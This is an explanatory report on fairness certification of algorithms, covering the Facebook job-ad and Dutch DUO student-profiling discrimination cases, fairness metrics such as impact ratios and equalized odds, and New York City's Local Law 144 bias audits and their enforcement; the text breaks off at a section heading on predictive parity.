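# Fairness certification of AI systems and discrimination against women and ethnic minorities

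## Algorithmic discrimination and what a fairness certificate claims

Fairness certification is an attempt to establish, by audit, test or formal assessment, that an algorithm does not discriminate against the people it sorts. Employers use such algorithms to rank job applicants, banks to score borrowers, and public agencies to decide whom to investigate. Discrimination law forbids these organisations to disadvantage people on grounds such as sex or ethnic origin, whether a person or a computer makes the decision. People who share one of these traits form a protected group. Many of the best-documented cases of algorithmic discrimination concern women and ethnic minorities.

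A fairness certificate is an assessor's statement that a system, or the company that develops it, meets specified requirements on discrimination. Its value depends on those requirements, and assessors can choose among several competing definitions of fairness. Two recent European cases illustrate the kinds of discrimination a certifier would have to detect.

### Job ads on Facebook

In 2023 the campaign group Global Witness bought job ads on Facebook in France, Ireland, the Netherlands, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. In the Netherlands, according to the Curaçao Chronicle, the group placed nine gender-neutral ads for real vacancies on the job site Indeed and asked Facebook to show them to residents aged 18 or over. It did not target the ads by sex. Facebook requires advertisers to choose a campaign objective, and *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm* (2023) explains that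 Global Witness chose one under which Facebook's algorithm shows an ad to the eligible users it predicts are most likely to click.

In France, Facebook showed an ad for preschool teachers to women 93% of the time and an ad for mechanics to women 6% of the time, according to figures cited in Napolitano's *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means* (2026). The British think tank Ekklesia published more of the results. Women made up a quarter of the French users who saw an ad for a pilot, and men made up 12% of those who saw one for a psychologist. In the Netherlands, women made up 97% of the people who saw an ad for a receptionist, and men made up 79% of those who saw one for a chef. An earlier experiment in five European countries had found a similar pattern. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated discrimination*, which reports that experiment, describes a second round of targeting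 that platforms carry out without the advertiser's knowledge.

Global Witness could see who received the ads but not the model, so its figures establish a gap without showing its cause. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which ruled on the complaint in February 2025, held that under equality law the experiment still created a presumption of indirect sex discrimination, which Meta, Facebook's owner, had to rebut. The complainants' law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira, reports in *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination* that Meta failed to do so. The Institute also held that Meta has a duty to monitor its ad algorithm for stereotyping and to counteract what it finds. On 10 October 2025, France's equality regulator, the Défenseur des Droits, decided that the system treats users differently because of their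 gender and that this amounts to indirect discrimination, as Reuters reported in *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

Meta first replied, in 2023, that it does not let advertisers target job ads by gender. That was true, but Global Witness had not targeted its ads by gender. Meta gave the French regulator a better argument. As Napolitano summarises it, the algorithm looks for the people most interested in an ad, much as a sports brand advertises in a sports magazine rather than a gardening one. Some of the gap may reflect what men and women tend to click on. But predicted interest does not measure who could do the job, and a woman who would have liked to train as a mechanic cannot click on an ad she is never shown. The French regulator gave Meta three months to present remedies. A spokesperson replied, "We disagree with this decision and are assessing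 our options" (quoted in HCAMag, *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*).

### Fraud checks on Dutch students

Dutch students who live away from their parents receive a larger grant than those who live at home. The difference is now about €2,300 a year, and some students claim the larger grant while still living with their parents. From 2012 to 2023 the Education Executive Agency, known as DUO, looked for these students with a simple points system, which Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues describe in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2026). The system gave more than 350,000 students a score between 0 and 180 based on their type of education, age and distance from their parents' address. It did not use ethnic origin. Vocational students, younger students and students who lived close to their parents scored higher. DUO treated 60 points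 or more as high risk, and its staff then picked students to investigate, mostly from the higher categories.

Journalists noticed the pattern first. The broadcaster NOS and the investigative platform Investico interviewed 32 lawyers who had defended accused students over ten years, and 97% of the lawyers' 376 cases involved students with ethnic minority roots (DutchNews.nl, 2023). This figure covers only students who found a lawyer, and they may differ from the rest. Nobody yet had hard figures on the origin of all the students DUO had checked, and investigators worked from surnames and estimates, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024).

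Firmer evidence came in May 2024, when Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, gave DUO and the Dutch non-profit Algorithm Audit group-level data on students' origins for five separate years. The data allowed a comparison at each stage of the process. Even among students with low risk scores, those of non-European descent received more home visits than others. An inspection of the points system alone would not have revealed this, because the
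choices DUO's staff made by hand had added to the effect of the rule.

The Dutch government, unlike Meta, accepted the findings against it. It apologised in 2024, and it repaid the fines and the grants it had reclaimed. Cursor reported in *Compensation for students DUO discriminated against* that in 2026 the government set aside €80 million for compensation, half of it for running the scheme. About 10,000 students whom DUO had fined or made to repay can receive €2,000 each. Another 12,000, whom inspectors visited but who faced no financial consequences, can receive €500 each.

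### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination, which US lawyers call disparate treatment, means treating someone worse because of a protected trait. A hiring program instructed to reject women would be a plain case. Former employees of a start-up in Alsace have accused it of building similar software that screened out women, older people and applicants of African origin, according to Boursorama's *Ni femmes, ni profils "exotiques"* (2026). The company disputes the accusation.

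Indirect discrimination, or disparate impact, occurs when a neutral-looking rule disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. The doctrine is now in dispute in the United States. Holstege and colleagues cite a case in which the Court of Justice of the European Union found that a Spanish pension rule indirectly discriminated against women. The rule distinguished between part-time and full-time workers and did not mention sex, but more than 80% of Spain's part-time workers in 2012 were women.

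Under EU law, a rule that puts a group at a disadvantage can still be lawful if the organisation shows that it pursues a legitimate aim and that the means are appropriate and necessary. DUO's aim of stopping people from claiming money they were not entitled to was legitimate, but its means were a problem. The Dutch data protection authority concluded that DUO had drawn its risk factors from "experience and common sense" without objective justification, as DataGuidance reported. In a written answer to the Dutch lower house (Tweede Kamer, 2024), the government conceded that type of education was too weakly connected with misuse of the grant to serve as a selection criterion. The government added that education falls outside the country's equal treatment act, which covers only the personal traits it names. The act does apply when a rule about education disadvantages a group it protects.

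A certifier can use statistics to measure the disadvantage, but deciding whether it is sufficiently justified requires a legal judgment about aims and alternatives. Holstege and colleagues warn that their own detection tool cannot establish prohibited discrimination without human experts.

The line between direct and indirect discrimination is also less clear than the definitions suggest. Berty Bannor, a lawyer at Bureau Clara Wichmann, the women's rights organisation that brought the Dutch complaint against Meta, has said that the company acknowledged at the hearing that its algorithm uses gender, along with age, interests and location, to decide who sees an ad (Anadolu Ajansı, *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, 2026). If so, the case could arguably be one of direct discrimination, although both regulators called it indirect. The distinction matters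 because direct discrimination is much harder to justify under EU law.

### How a model discriminates without knowing sex or ethnicity

Deleting the columns for sex and ethnicity from a dataset prevents a model from using them directly, but it does little to prevent indirect discrimination, because other columns can reveal the same information.

Proxies are the most familiar of these. A proxy is a characteristic that correlates with membership of a protected group, as part-time work does with being a woman. DUO's three criteria were proxies for migration background, and Holstege and colleagues measured how strongly. They took the 214,599 students of 2014 who had a usable score from the system and used a clustering program to group them by education, age and distance, without any data on origin. They then used national statistics to estimate how many students in each cluster had a non-European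 background, meaning that the student or at least one parent was born outside Europe.

| Cluster of students, 2014 | Students | Scored as high risk | Estimated non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| More often vocational, living closer to parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |
| Mostly higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| University only, usually far from parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |

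These rows allow a rough estimate of the gap between groups, assuming that the rule flagged students of every background equally often within each cluster. About 28% of students with a non-European background would then have been classed as high risk, compared with 18% of other students. This difference comes entirely from how the two groups are distributed across the clusters. The true gap may be larger or smaller, because students within a cluster still differ in age, education and distance.

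A model can also learn from biased labels. A label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict, such as "good hire" or "fraud". If managers used to turn down capable women, a model trained on their decisions will learn to turn them down too, and it will look accurate when its developer checks it against the same records. Fraud labels have a related defect, because an agency finds fraud only where it looks. In the two years of DUO data that Holstege and colleagues studied, only 3,179 of 298,882 students had been manually reviewed, and DUO had aimed most of its investigations at students with high scores. A new model trained on those reviews would partly reproduce DUO's earlier choices about whom to investigate. The evidence behind the labels was also poor, and DUO lost a quarter of the cases that went to court.

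Labels can also reflect users' preferences, and an app that learns from whom people choose will learn their prejudices along with their tastes. *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) discusses a dating company that suspected its own algorithm of discriminating against dark-skinned users. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found in 2023 that the suspicion was justified and told the company to prevent the discrimination.

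Unrepresentative data can lead to discrimination even when every label is correct. Suppose a developer trains a model on the records of 1,900 men and 100 women, and some feature, such as a gap in employment, predicts poor performance among the men but not among the women. Relying on that feature might remove one error per hundred men and add ten errors per hundred women. The model would then make 19 fewer errors on men and 10 more on women, a net reduction of 9. A training procedure that minimises total errors will therefore use the feature, although it makes the model much less accurate for women.

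### Audits, certificates and declarations

After the DUO affair, a Dutch state commission advised the government to stop data-driven profiling and check people at random or check everyone, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission*. Giving up profiling is the most direct answer to a discriminatory algorithm, and an organisation considering a certificate ought to consider it too. If the government wants to keep profiling, the commission added, it should first show that profiling is necessary and proportionate, and test it for discriminatory effects. Such testing goes by several easily confused names.

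A bias audit examines how a system's outputs differ between groups. It may or may not have a pass mark. Algorithm Audit's study of DUO ended in findings and recommendations. New York City has required independent audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. Auditors there must report the impact ratio, which compares groups' chances of selection.

In certification, an assessor compares a system with a set of requirements and issues a certificate if the system meets them. Some requirements concern the system's outputs, and others concern the developer's procedures. Readers should check which kind a certificate covers, because a company can have an orderly process for reviewing bias and still sell a product that nobody has tested on women.

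In law, a conformity assessment is the procedure by which a provider shows that a product meets legal requirements before anyone sells or uses it. The EU's AI Act requires one for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used in employment, credit, education and welfare. A European standard on testing for bias is in draft. In a self-declaration, the provider states on its own authority that it meets the requirements.

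An organisation can examine its own system, which is called first-party assessment, or an outside body can do it, which is called third-party assessment. Conformity assessment can take either form, and Napolitano points out that under the AI Act most developers of high-risk systems will assess themselves. Britain's benefits department, for example, assessed its own fraud model in *UC Advances model fairness assessment* (2025). It weighed the statistical results together with wider factors, including payment delays, to judge whether it was reasonable to keep using the model.

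Insiders have the data and understand the system, but they have a stake in the result. Outsiders are more credible but often see less. Holstege and colleagues list restricted access to data and disagreement over who counts as a legitimate auditor among the obstacles auditors frequently meet. Global Witness had only the access any advertiser gets. Its experiment worked because outsiders can buy ads and observe how they are delivered, which they can't do with a bank's credit model or an employer's screening software.

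### What a certifier does

The certifier first defines the scope, which states the system and version, the decision it is used for, and where the process starts and stops. If someone had certified only DUO's points system, the certificate would not have covered the staff who chose students for home visits, and would have missed part of the discrimination.

Next the certifier names the groups to compare. A result for one group is weak evidence about another. The Dutch complaint against Meta alleged discrimination by age as well as sex, and the Institute upheld only the part about sex.

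The certifier then chooses a metric, which is the quantity that should be equal or nearly equal across groups, and a tolerance, which is the largest gap that still passes. Holstege and colleagues compared the probability of a high-risk classification across groups. Their reasons were that European law on indirect discrimination concerns adverse effects on groups and that they knew the true outcome for very few students. Certifiers should fix the tolerance before they see any results, or they will be tempted to set it just above whatever gap they find.

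Obtaining the data can be the hardest part. Organisations often do not record ethnicity, and European data protection law restricts its collection. In the DUO case, Statistics Netherlands solved this by releasing only group totals, rounded to the nearest ten, and withholding results for groups of fewer than ten people.

Once the certifier has the data, it runs the test and checks whether chance could explain the gap. If the gap exceeds the tolerance, the developer corrects the system and the certifier tests it again. The certifier then reports the result with the scope, groups, metric, tolerance and data behind it, because a reader cannot tell what the certificate claims without these details. The certifier has to repeat the test from time to time, since the developer may retrain the model and the mix of applicants may shift.

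### A hiring tool in numbers

To illustrate the choice of metric, suppose an employer uses a tool that reads applications and recommends candidates for interview. A thousand men and a thousand women apply. Assume also that we know which of them are qualified.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified | 500 | 300 |
| Recommended and qualified (true positives) | 400 | 240 |
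| Recommended but unqualified (false positives) | 100 | 140 |
| Qualified but not recommended (false negatives) | 100 | 60 |
| Unqualified and not recommended (true negatives) | 400 | 560 |
| All recommended | 500 | 380 |

"Positive" refers to the tool's decision, here a recommendation, and "true" or "false" to whether the decision was right. A true positive is a qualified applicant whom the tool recommends, and a false positive is an unqualified applicant whom it recommends. The false negatives are the 100 men and 60 women who were qualified but whom the tool did not recommend, and they are the people most likely to complain.

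The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision. It is 50% for men (500 out of 1,000) and 38% for women (380 out of 1,000). The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome the tool tries to predict, here being qualified. It is 50% for men and 30% for women. Unlike the selection rate, which describes what the tool does, the base rate describes the applicants, or more exactly the employer's records about them.

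That caveat matters because the records may be wrong. Fewer of the women may have had the right training, or past managers may have underrated them. If the employer had wrongly marked 100 capable women as unqualified, the women's true base rate would be 40%, and any of those 100 whom the tool recommended would become true positives instead of false positives. The women's overall selection rate would still be 38%, because an auditor can calculate it without knowing who is qualified.

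## Equal selection rates and New York's bias audits

The hiring tool recommended 50% of the men who applied and 38% of the women. The simplest fairness test compares these two rates and uses no other information about the applicants. New York City's bias audit law is built around this comparison, and the audits that employers have published since 2023 show how the test works in practice.

### Demographic parity and the four-fifths rule

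A tool satisfies demographic parity when it selects every group at the same rate. For any two groups a and b, this means

P(selected | group a) = P(selected | group b)

where the vertical bar stands for "given", so that the left side is the chance of selection for someone in group a. Real rates almost never match exactly, and auditors therefore measure how far apart they are. Subtracting one rate from the other gives a gap of 12 percentage points in the example. The usual American practice is to divide:

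impact ratio of a group = selection rate of that group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

For women the impact ratio is 0.38 ÷ 0.50, or 0.76. Men, as the most selected group, have a ratio of 1.

The four-fifths rule adds a threshold of 0.8. Under US guidelines quoted in *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), federal agencies will generally treat a lower ratio "as evidence of adverse impact". The hiring tool's ratio of 0.76 is below the threshold. The tool would have had to recommend 400 women, 20 more than it did, to reach 0.8, and 500 to reach parity. The rule does not determine whether an employer has broken the law. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on workplace discrimination, calls it "merely a rule of thumb".

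Because the audit divides one selection rate by another, the result depends on how selective the tool is. The same 12-point gap gives a ratio of 0.87, which passes, when the selection rates are 90% and 78%, but 0.40 when they are 20% and 8%. The result also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. The tool rejected 50% of men and 62% of women. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.81, so an auditor who compared rejection rates would have passed the tool. The favourable outcome is usually obvious, but Gerchick and colleagues found two products, a plagiarism detector and an image analyser, for which selection was unfavourable to the applicant, and they excluded both from their calculations.

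### What the selection rate leaves out

Auditors like this measure because they need only a log of decisions and each applicant's group. They do not need to know who was qualified, which employers rarely know because nobody learns how a rejected applicant would have done the job. The measure also suits the law on indirect discrimination, as Holstege and colleagues noted in the DUO case.

However, because demographic parity ignores qualifications, a tool can satisfy it by choosing women at random. Suppose the developer repairs the hiring tool by leaving its decisions about men unchanged and selecting 500 women by lottery. Both selection rates are now 50%, so demographic parity holds. But only about 150 of the 500 women would be qualified, compared with 400 of the 500 men. About half of all the qualified women would miss out on an interview, and many of the women who got one would do badly.

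Suppose the employer replaces the flawed tool with one that makes no mistakes. The new tool recommends the 500 qualified men and the 300 qualified women, and its impact ratio is 0.60, lower than the old tool's. If the employer's records are accurate, a perfect tool fails the four-fifths rule, even though a lottery would pass it. If the records understate the women's abilities, the low ratio is a useful warning. An auditor who has only the selection rates cannot tell which situation applies.

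Selection rates also depend on who applies. If another 200 men with no chance of getting the job apply and the tool rejects them all, the men's selection rate drops from 50% to 42% and the women's impact ratio rises from 0.76 to 0.91, although the tool treats every woman as before. Audits also don't count people who never apply, so an audit of a garage's screening software would leave out the women to whom Facebook never showed the garage's advertisement.

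### Comparing people who are alike in a legitimate factor

An employer with a low impact ratio will often reply that the men and women who applied differed in something that matters for the job. Conditional demographic parity takes account of this reply. It requires equal selection rates among people who have the same value of some legitimate factor, L:

P(selected | group a, L = l) = P(selected | group b, L = l), for every value l

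Suppose the employer argues that the job calls for five years of unbroken work experience, and the auditor splits the applicants accordingly.

| Recommended by the tool | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| With five unbroken years | 420 of 600 (70%) | 252 of 360 (70%) |
| Without five unbroken years | 80 of 400 (20%) | 128 of 640 (20%) |
| All applicants | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 380 of 1,000 (38%) |

The tool now passes. Men and women in the same row do equally well, and the whole gap arises because 60% of the men but only 36% of the women have the required experience.

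Whether this clears the employer depends on the factor. A woman with ten years of experience might lack five unbroken years because she took time off to have a child. If such breaks do not affect how well people do the job, unbroken experience is a proxy for sex, and the conditional test hides the discrimination it was supposed to detect. But few people would object if a hospital compared only applicants with a medical licence, since the others could not lawfully do the work.

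The two European cases described earlier depended on disputes of this kind. If DUO's points system treated students of every background alike within each cluster, an auditor who compared only students alike in education, age and distance from home would have found no disparity. The question was whether those three factors were good grounds for suspicion. Meta likewise argued in France, in effect, that the right comparison was between men and women who were equally interested in an ad.

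Conditioning on enough factors can hide any disparity. If the auditor compares only people to whom the tool gave the same score, every tool with a single cutoff will pass, because people with the same score receive the same decision. Someone other than the developer should therefore choose the factors, and should do so before seeing the results. Each extra factor also divides the applicants into smaller groups, in which chance differences are larger.

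People widely agree that a legitimate factor must bear on the job, but they disagree about job-related factors that reflect earlier discrimination. Some argue that an employer did not cause unequal schooling and may fairly compare applicants with the same degree. Others argue that certifying a system on the basis of this comparison means approving of passing on an old disadvantage. Courts usually ask a narrower question. An amendment to New York State's human rights law, discussed in JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, refers to whether a practice is consistent with business necessity and whether a less discriminatory practice could meet the same need.

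Conditioning can also reveal a gap that doesn't appear in the overall figures. An employer may favour men for every type of job and still select men and women at equal rates overall, if a larger share of the women apply for jobs with high selection rates.

### What Local Law 144 requires

New York's City Council passed Local Law 144 in November 2021. After two rounds of rule-making, the city began to enforce it on 5 July 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Null Compliance* as the world's first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The law uses selection rates without adjusting them for legitimate factors.

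New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using an automated tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The law covers tools that use machine learning, statistical modelling or similar techniques to produce a score, classification or recommendation, and that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion.

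The department's rules define that phrase narrowly. The employer must rely on the tool's output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule other conclusions. The law therefore covers an employer that gives the tool's score a weight of 40% and two interviewers 30% each, but not one that gives all three equal weight. A computer must also have helped to choose the tool's inputs or their weights, so a points system that officials drew up by hand, as DUO's was, would seem to fall outside the law. Facebook's delivery of job ads would also seem to fall outside it, because the rules define a candidate as someone who has already applied for a specific position.

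The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must have no job with or financial interest in the employer or the vendor. What the auditor calculates depends on the type of tool:

- For a tool that selects people or sorts them into classes, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate.
- For a tool that gives scores, the auditor calculates each group's scoring rate, which is the share of the group that scores above the median of the whole sample.

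In both cases the auditor divides each group's rate by the highest rate of any group to obtain the impact ratio. The auditor does this for men and women, for each racial and ethnic category that the federal government uses in employment statistics, and for each combination of sex and racial or ethnic category, such as Black women or Asian men.

These combinations, known as intersectional categories, can reveal gaps that do not appear in the separate comparisons. For example, if four groups are equal in size and a tool selects 40% of white men, 60% of white women, 60% of Black men and 40% of Black women, then men and women each have a selection rate of 50%, and so do white and Black applicants. But the impact ratio for Black women is 0.67.

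Intersectional groups can be very small, though. In a worked example in the city's rules, a hypothetical tool selects 48% of men and 47% of women, and no racial or ethnic group has a ratio below 0.84. The only ratio under 0.8 is for Native American and Alaska Native women, of whom the tool selected 7 out of 17. Selecting one more would have raised their ratio from 0.79 to 0.90. The rules allow an auditor to omit the impact ratio for a category that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as the summary explains the omission and still gives the group's size and rate.

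The employer has to post the summary on the employment section of its website and keep it there for at least six months after it last uses the tool. The summary must give the source of the data, each group's number of applicants, rate and ratio, and the number of people whose sex or ethnicity is unknown. The employer must also give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using a tool. They may ask for another selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one. A first violation carries a fine of up to $500 and later ones up to $1,500, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

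Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. Another example in the rules concerns a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". A quarter of Asian women score above the median, compared with three-quarters of Hispanic men, which gives an impact ratio of 0.33. The city uses this example to show how to conduct an audit, and nothing in the law would stop the employer from using the tool. JD Supra notes that, under the department's guidance, employers need not act on the results. The invented hiring tool, with its ratio of 0.76, could also stay in use once its owner had published the figure.

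Wright and colleagues explain that the drafters were counting on publicity to steer job seekers away from employers with poor results and to push employers to look for fairer tools. But no federal body has promised to protect employers from being sued over poor results they publish, so complying with the city's law may expose them to liability under other discrimination laws.

### The median and the real cutoff

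Employers who use scores rarely interview everyone in the top half. Suppose the hiring tool gives each of the 2,000 applicants a score and recommends the 880 with the highest scores, the same 500 men and 380 women as before. The table shows how the impact ratio could change with the cutoff.

| Cutoff | Men above it | Women above it | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median (top 1,000) | 550 | 450 | 0.82 |
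| Cutoff the tool uses (top 880) | 500 | 380 | 0.76 |
| Cutoff for a shortlist (top 200) | 125 | 75 | 0.60 |

An auditor who followed the city's rule for scoring tools would report 0.82, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. The employer's actual decisions fail it, and those of an employer who interviewed only the top 200 would fail by far more. All three rows describe the same model and applicants. In this example, women are scarcest among the highest scores, so the gap grows as the employer becomes more selective. With other scores, the median could instead exaggerate the gap, for example for an employer who used the tool only to reject the bottom tenth.

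For this reason, Gerchick and colleagues call the choice of the median unrealistic. They recommend that auditors measure disparities across the range of scores and that employers disclose the cutoffs they set. The city would then have to collect more information from employers, since two firms that rent the same tool may use different cutoffs.

### How many employers published an audit

Five months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for evidence of compliance, searching as a job seeker might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%).

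The figures do not show that 95% of the employers were breaking the law. Some may not have used automated tools. Others may have used one and decided, rightly or wrongly, that they did not give it enough weight for the law to apply. Two employers using identical software can have different legal duties because they describe their hiring processes differently. An employer might also have posted its audit where the students did not find it, or commissioned one without publishing it. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot tell whether the rest are violating the law.

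Wright and colleagues calculate that an employer using a tool unlawfully every day for a year would pay at most $547,500 in fines. A discrimination case can cost much more, so an employer that expects a bad audit result has reason to conclude that the law does not cover its tool and to publish nothing. The published audits therefore probably lean towards tools with good results, which makes them a doubtful guide to hiring software in general.

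### Results of the published audits

Gerchick and colleagues assembled a larger collection of 44 reports, published between July 2023 and early November 2024, which six researchers spent hundreds of hours finding. The reports contained 116 audits, each covering one tool used for one type of position, and included audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500. According to an industry report they cite, more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use applicant tracking software, although much of it may fall outside the law.

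In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. These low ratios all appeared in breakdowns by race or ethnicity, or by ethnicity and sex combined, and none appeared in comparisons of men with women. Gerchick and colleagues also treated each breakdown as a separate set of results, and found a ratio below 0.8 in 23% of the sets. In 41% of the sets with a low ratio, the tool had selected a non-white group at less than four-fifths of the rate for a white group. The other 59% showed no clear pattern.

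These findings look much worse than those of Wright and colleagues, who found that 96% of the ratios in their smaller collection were above 0.8. Most of the difference may arise because Wright and colleagues counted individual ratios, while the 53% figure counts audits with at least one low ratio. A full audit in the city's format contains 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and fourteen for the combinations. If each ratio independently had a 4% chance of falling below 0.8, about 60% of audits would contain at least one low ratio. Small groups produce some low ratios by chance, so the 53% figure does not mean that half the tools treat some group badly. The absence of any low ratio for women as a whole is better news, but the doubts about which employers publish and about the median still apply.

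The audits varied greatly in quality. About 75% of the reports used historical data from real applicants, and 16% used test data, which the law permits when there is too little historical data. Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the source for the rest. In at least one audit that used test data, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. Random scores tend to satisfy demographic parity whatever the real tool does, because they don't depend on an applicant's sex or ethnicity.

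The impact ratio compares each group with the most selected group, so it should never exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1. Most of these came from one audit firm, DCI Consulting Group, whose method of combining data sometimes led it to compare groups with one that was not the most selected. Many reports also pooled applicants from several employers or jobs, which made it hard to tell what effect any one employer's tool had.

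Yearly renewal was also inconsistent. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 audit reports from 2023 but a 2024 successor for only 13 of them. Some employers may have stopped using their tools, and others overwrote the old report by posting the new one at the same web address.

The law sets no pass mark, but some auditors set their own. One displayed results in green, yellow and red, and marked every result for one tool green, although the audit used only test data. Another said that tools had "passed" its standards even when it did not know the race or sex of most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit by that firm in which a tool had failed. One vendor said its audit had ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but comparing selection rates cannot establish that.

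### What missing data could conceal

Applicants often decline to state their sex or ethnicity. In 83% of the audits, the auditor reported that this information was missing for some applicants, and in several audits far more applicants lacked it than had it. The city's rules require auditors to report the number of these applicants but leave them out of the calculations.

To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the highest and lowest selection rates that each group could have had. If x applicants did not state their group, and all of them in fact belonged to the group in question, then

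selected ÷ (applicants + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x) ÷ (applicants + x)

where "selected" and "applicants" count only people whose group is known. The lower limit applies if the tool rejected all the missing people, and the upper limit if it selected them all.

Suppose another 200 people had applied through the hiring tool without stating their sex. If all were women, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 32% (380 ÷ 1,200), if none of the 200 were selected, to 48% (580 ÷ 1,200), if all were. With the men's rate at 50%, the impact ratio could lie between 0.63 and 0.97. The tool could therefore have met or failed the four-fifths rule, despite its reported ratio of 0.76.

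Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the published audits and found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. They also tested a milder assumption, that the missing applicants were divided among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones. In the example, 100 of the 200 would then be women, and the ratio would lie between 0.69 and 0.87. Under this assumption, 28% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8.

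Both percentages describe worst cases, because they allow for the possibility that the tool rejected every member of the group who gave no details. They are not estimates of how many tools break the four-fifths rule. Employers could easily narrow the range, since they know how many of the people who gave no details went on to the next stage. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors publish selection rates for these applicants too.

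### Enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations.

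Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 problems concerned matters such as audit quality, auditor independence, the data and how employers had posted the results. Both write for DCI Consulting Group, which conducts such audits. The department had taken the 32 companies from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. The review therefore found these problems among companies that had at least tried to comply, and its count is weak evidence about those that published nothing.

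The department relied mainly on complaints and received few. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's helpline, 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. Even with a working helpline, applicants who receive no notice are unlikely to complain, because they have little reason to suspect that a tool was involved.

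Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, while the Comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement. The text favours the Comptroller's reading, because it lets the city's lawyers go to court to correct violations without requiring a complaint. However, it does not spell out any power to demand information from employers.

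The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, monitor yearly renewal and consult the city's technology office when it reviews audits. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

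The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) has since required a study of how automated tools affect the hiring and work of the city's own employees, but it leaves the audit requirements unchanged. Enforcement may be changing faster. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a department with a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a new research and analytics division. The firm advises companies to inventory the automated hiring tools they use. If the department obtained these inventories, it could begin to determine which employers without a published audit use a tool that the law covers, something Wright and colleagues could not do.

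## Equal error rates and equally reliable predictions

Besides comparing selection rates, an auditor who knows which applicants were qualified can test how often a tool is wrong about each group and how reliable its recommendations are for that group. The invented hiring tool is wrong about men and women equally often, but its recommendations are less reliable for women.

### Errors about qualified and unqualified people

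The true positive rate is the share of a group's qualified members whom the tool selects. Equal opportunity requires this rate to be the same in every group:

P(selected | qualified, group a) = P(selected | qualified, group b)

The hiring tool recommended 400 of the 500 qualified men and 240 of the 300 qualified women, a rate of 0.80 for both sexes, so equal opportunity holds. This criterion is relevant to the complaint of a qualified person whom the tool rejected. The lottery described earlier would have failed to meet the criterion, because its rate for qualified women would have been only about 0.50.

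The false positive rate is the share of a group's unqualified members whom the tool selects. Predictive equality requires this rate to be the same in every group:

P(selected | unqualified, group a) = P(selected | unqualified, group b)

The false positive rate is 0.20 for both men (100 of 500) and women (140 of 700). An unqualified applicant who gets an interview suffers little harm, but a borrower who gets a loan and cannot repay it may suffer a lot. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, point out that such borrowers face fees, penalties and trouble getting credit later. The false positive rate matters even more where being selected is bad for the person. In DUO's system, a false positive was an honest student whom the agency classed as high risk.

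A tool satisfies equalized odds if both rates are equal across groups, as they are here. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed this criterion, and a weaker version called equal opportunity, in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. A tool that makes no mistakes always satisfies equalized odds, but in the hiring example it would fail the four-fifths rule.

Equal accuracy is a much weaker requirement. The hiring tool is wrong about 200 men and 200 women. If its only errors had been recommending 200 unqualified men and rejecting 200 qualified women, it would still have been 80% accurate for each sex, but it would have rejected two-thirds of the qualified women and none of the qualified men. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) warn in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* that overall accuracy can hide such differences.

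### Predictive parity and calibration

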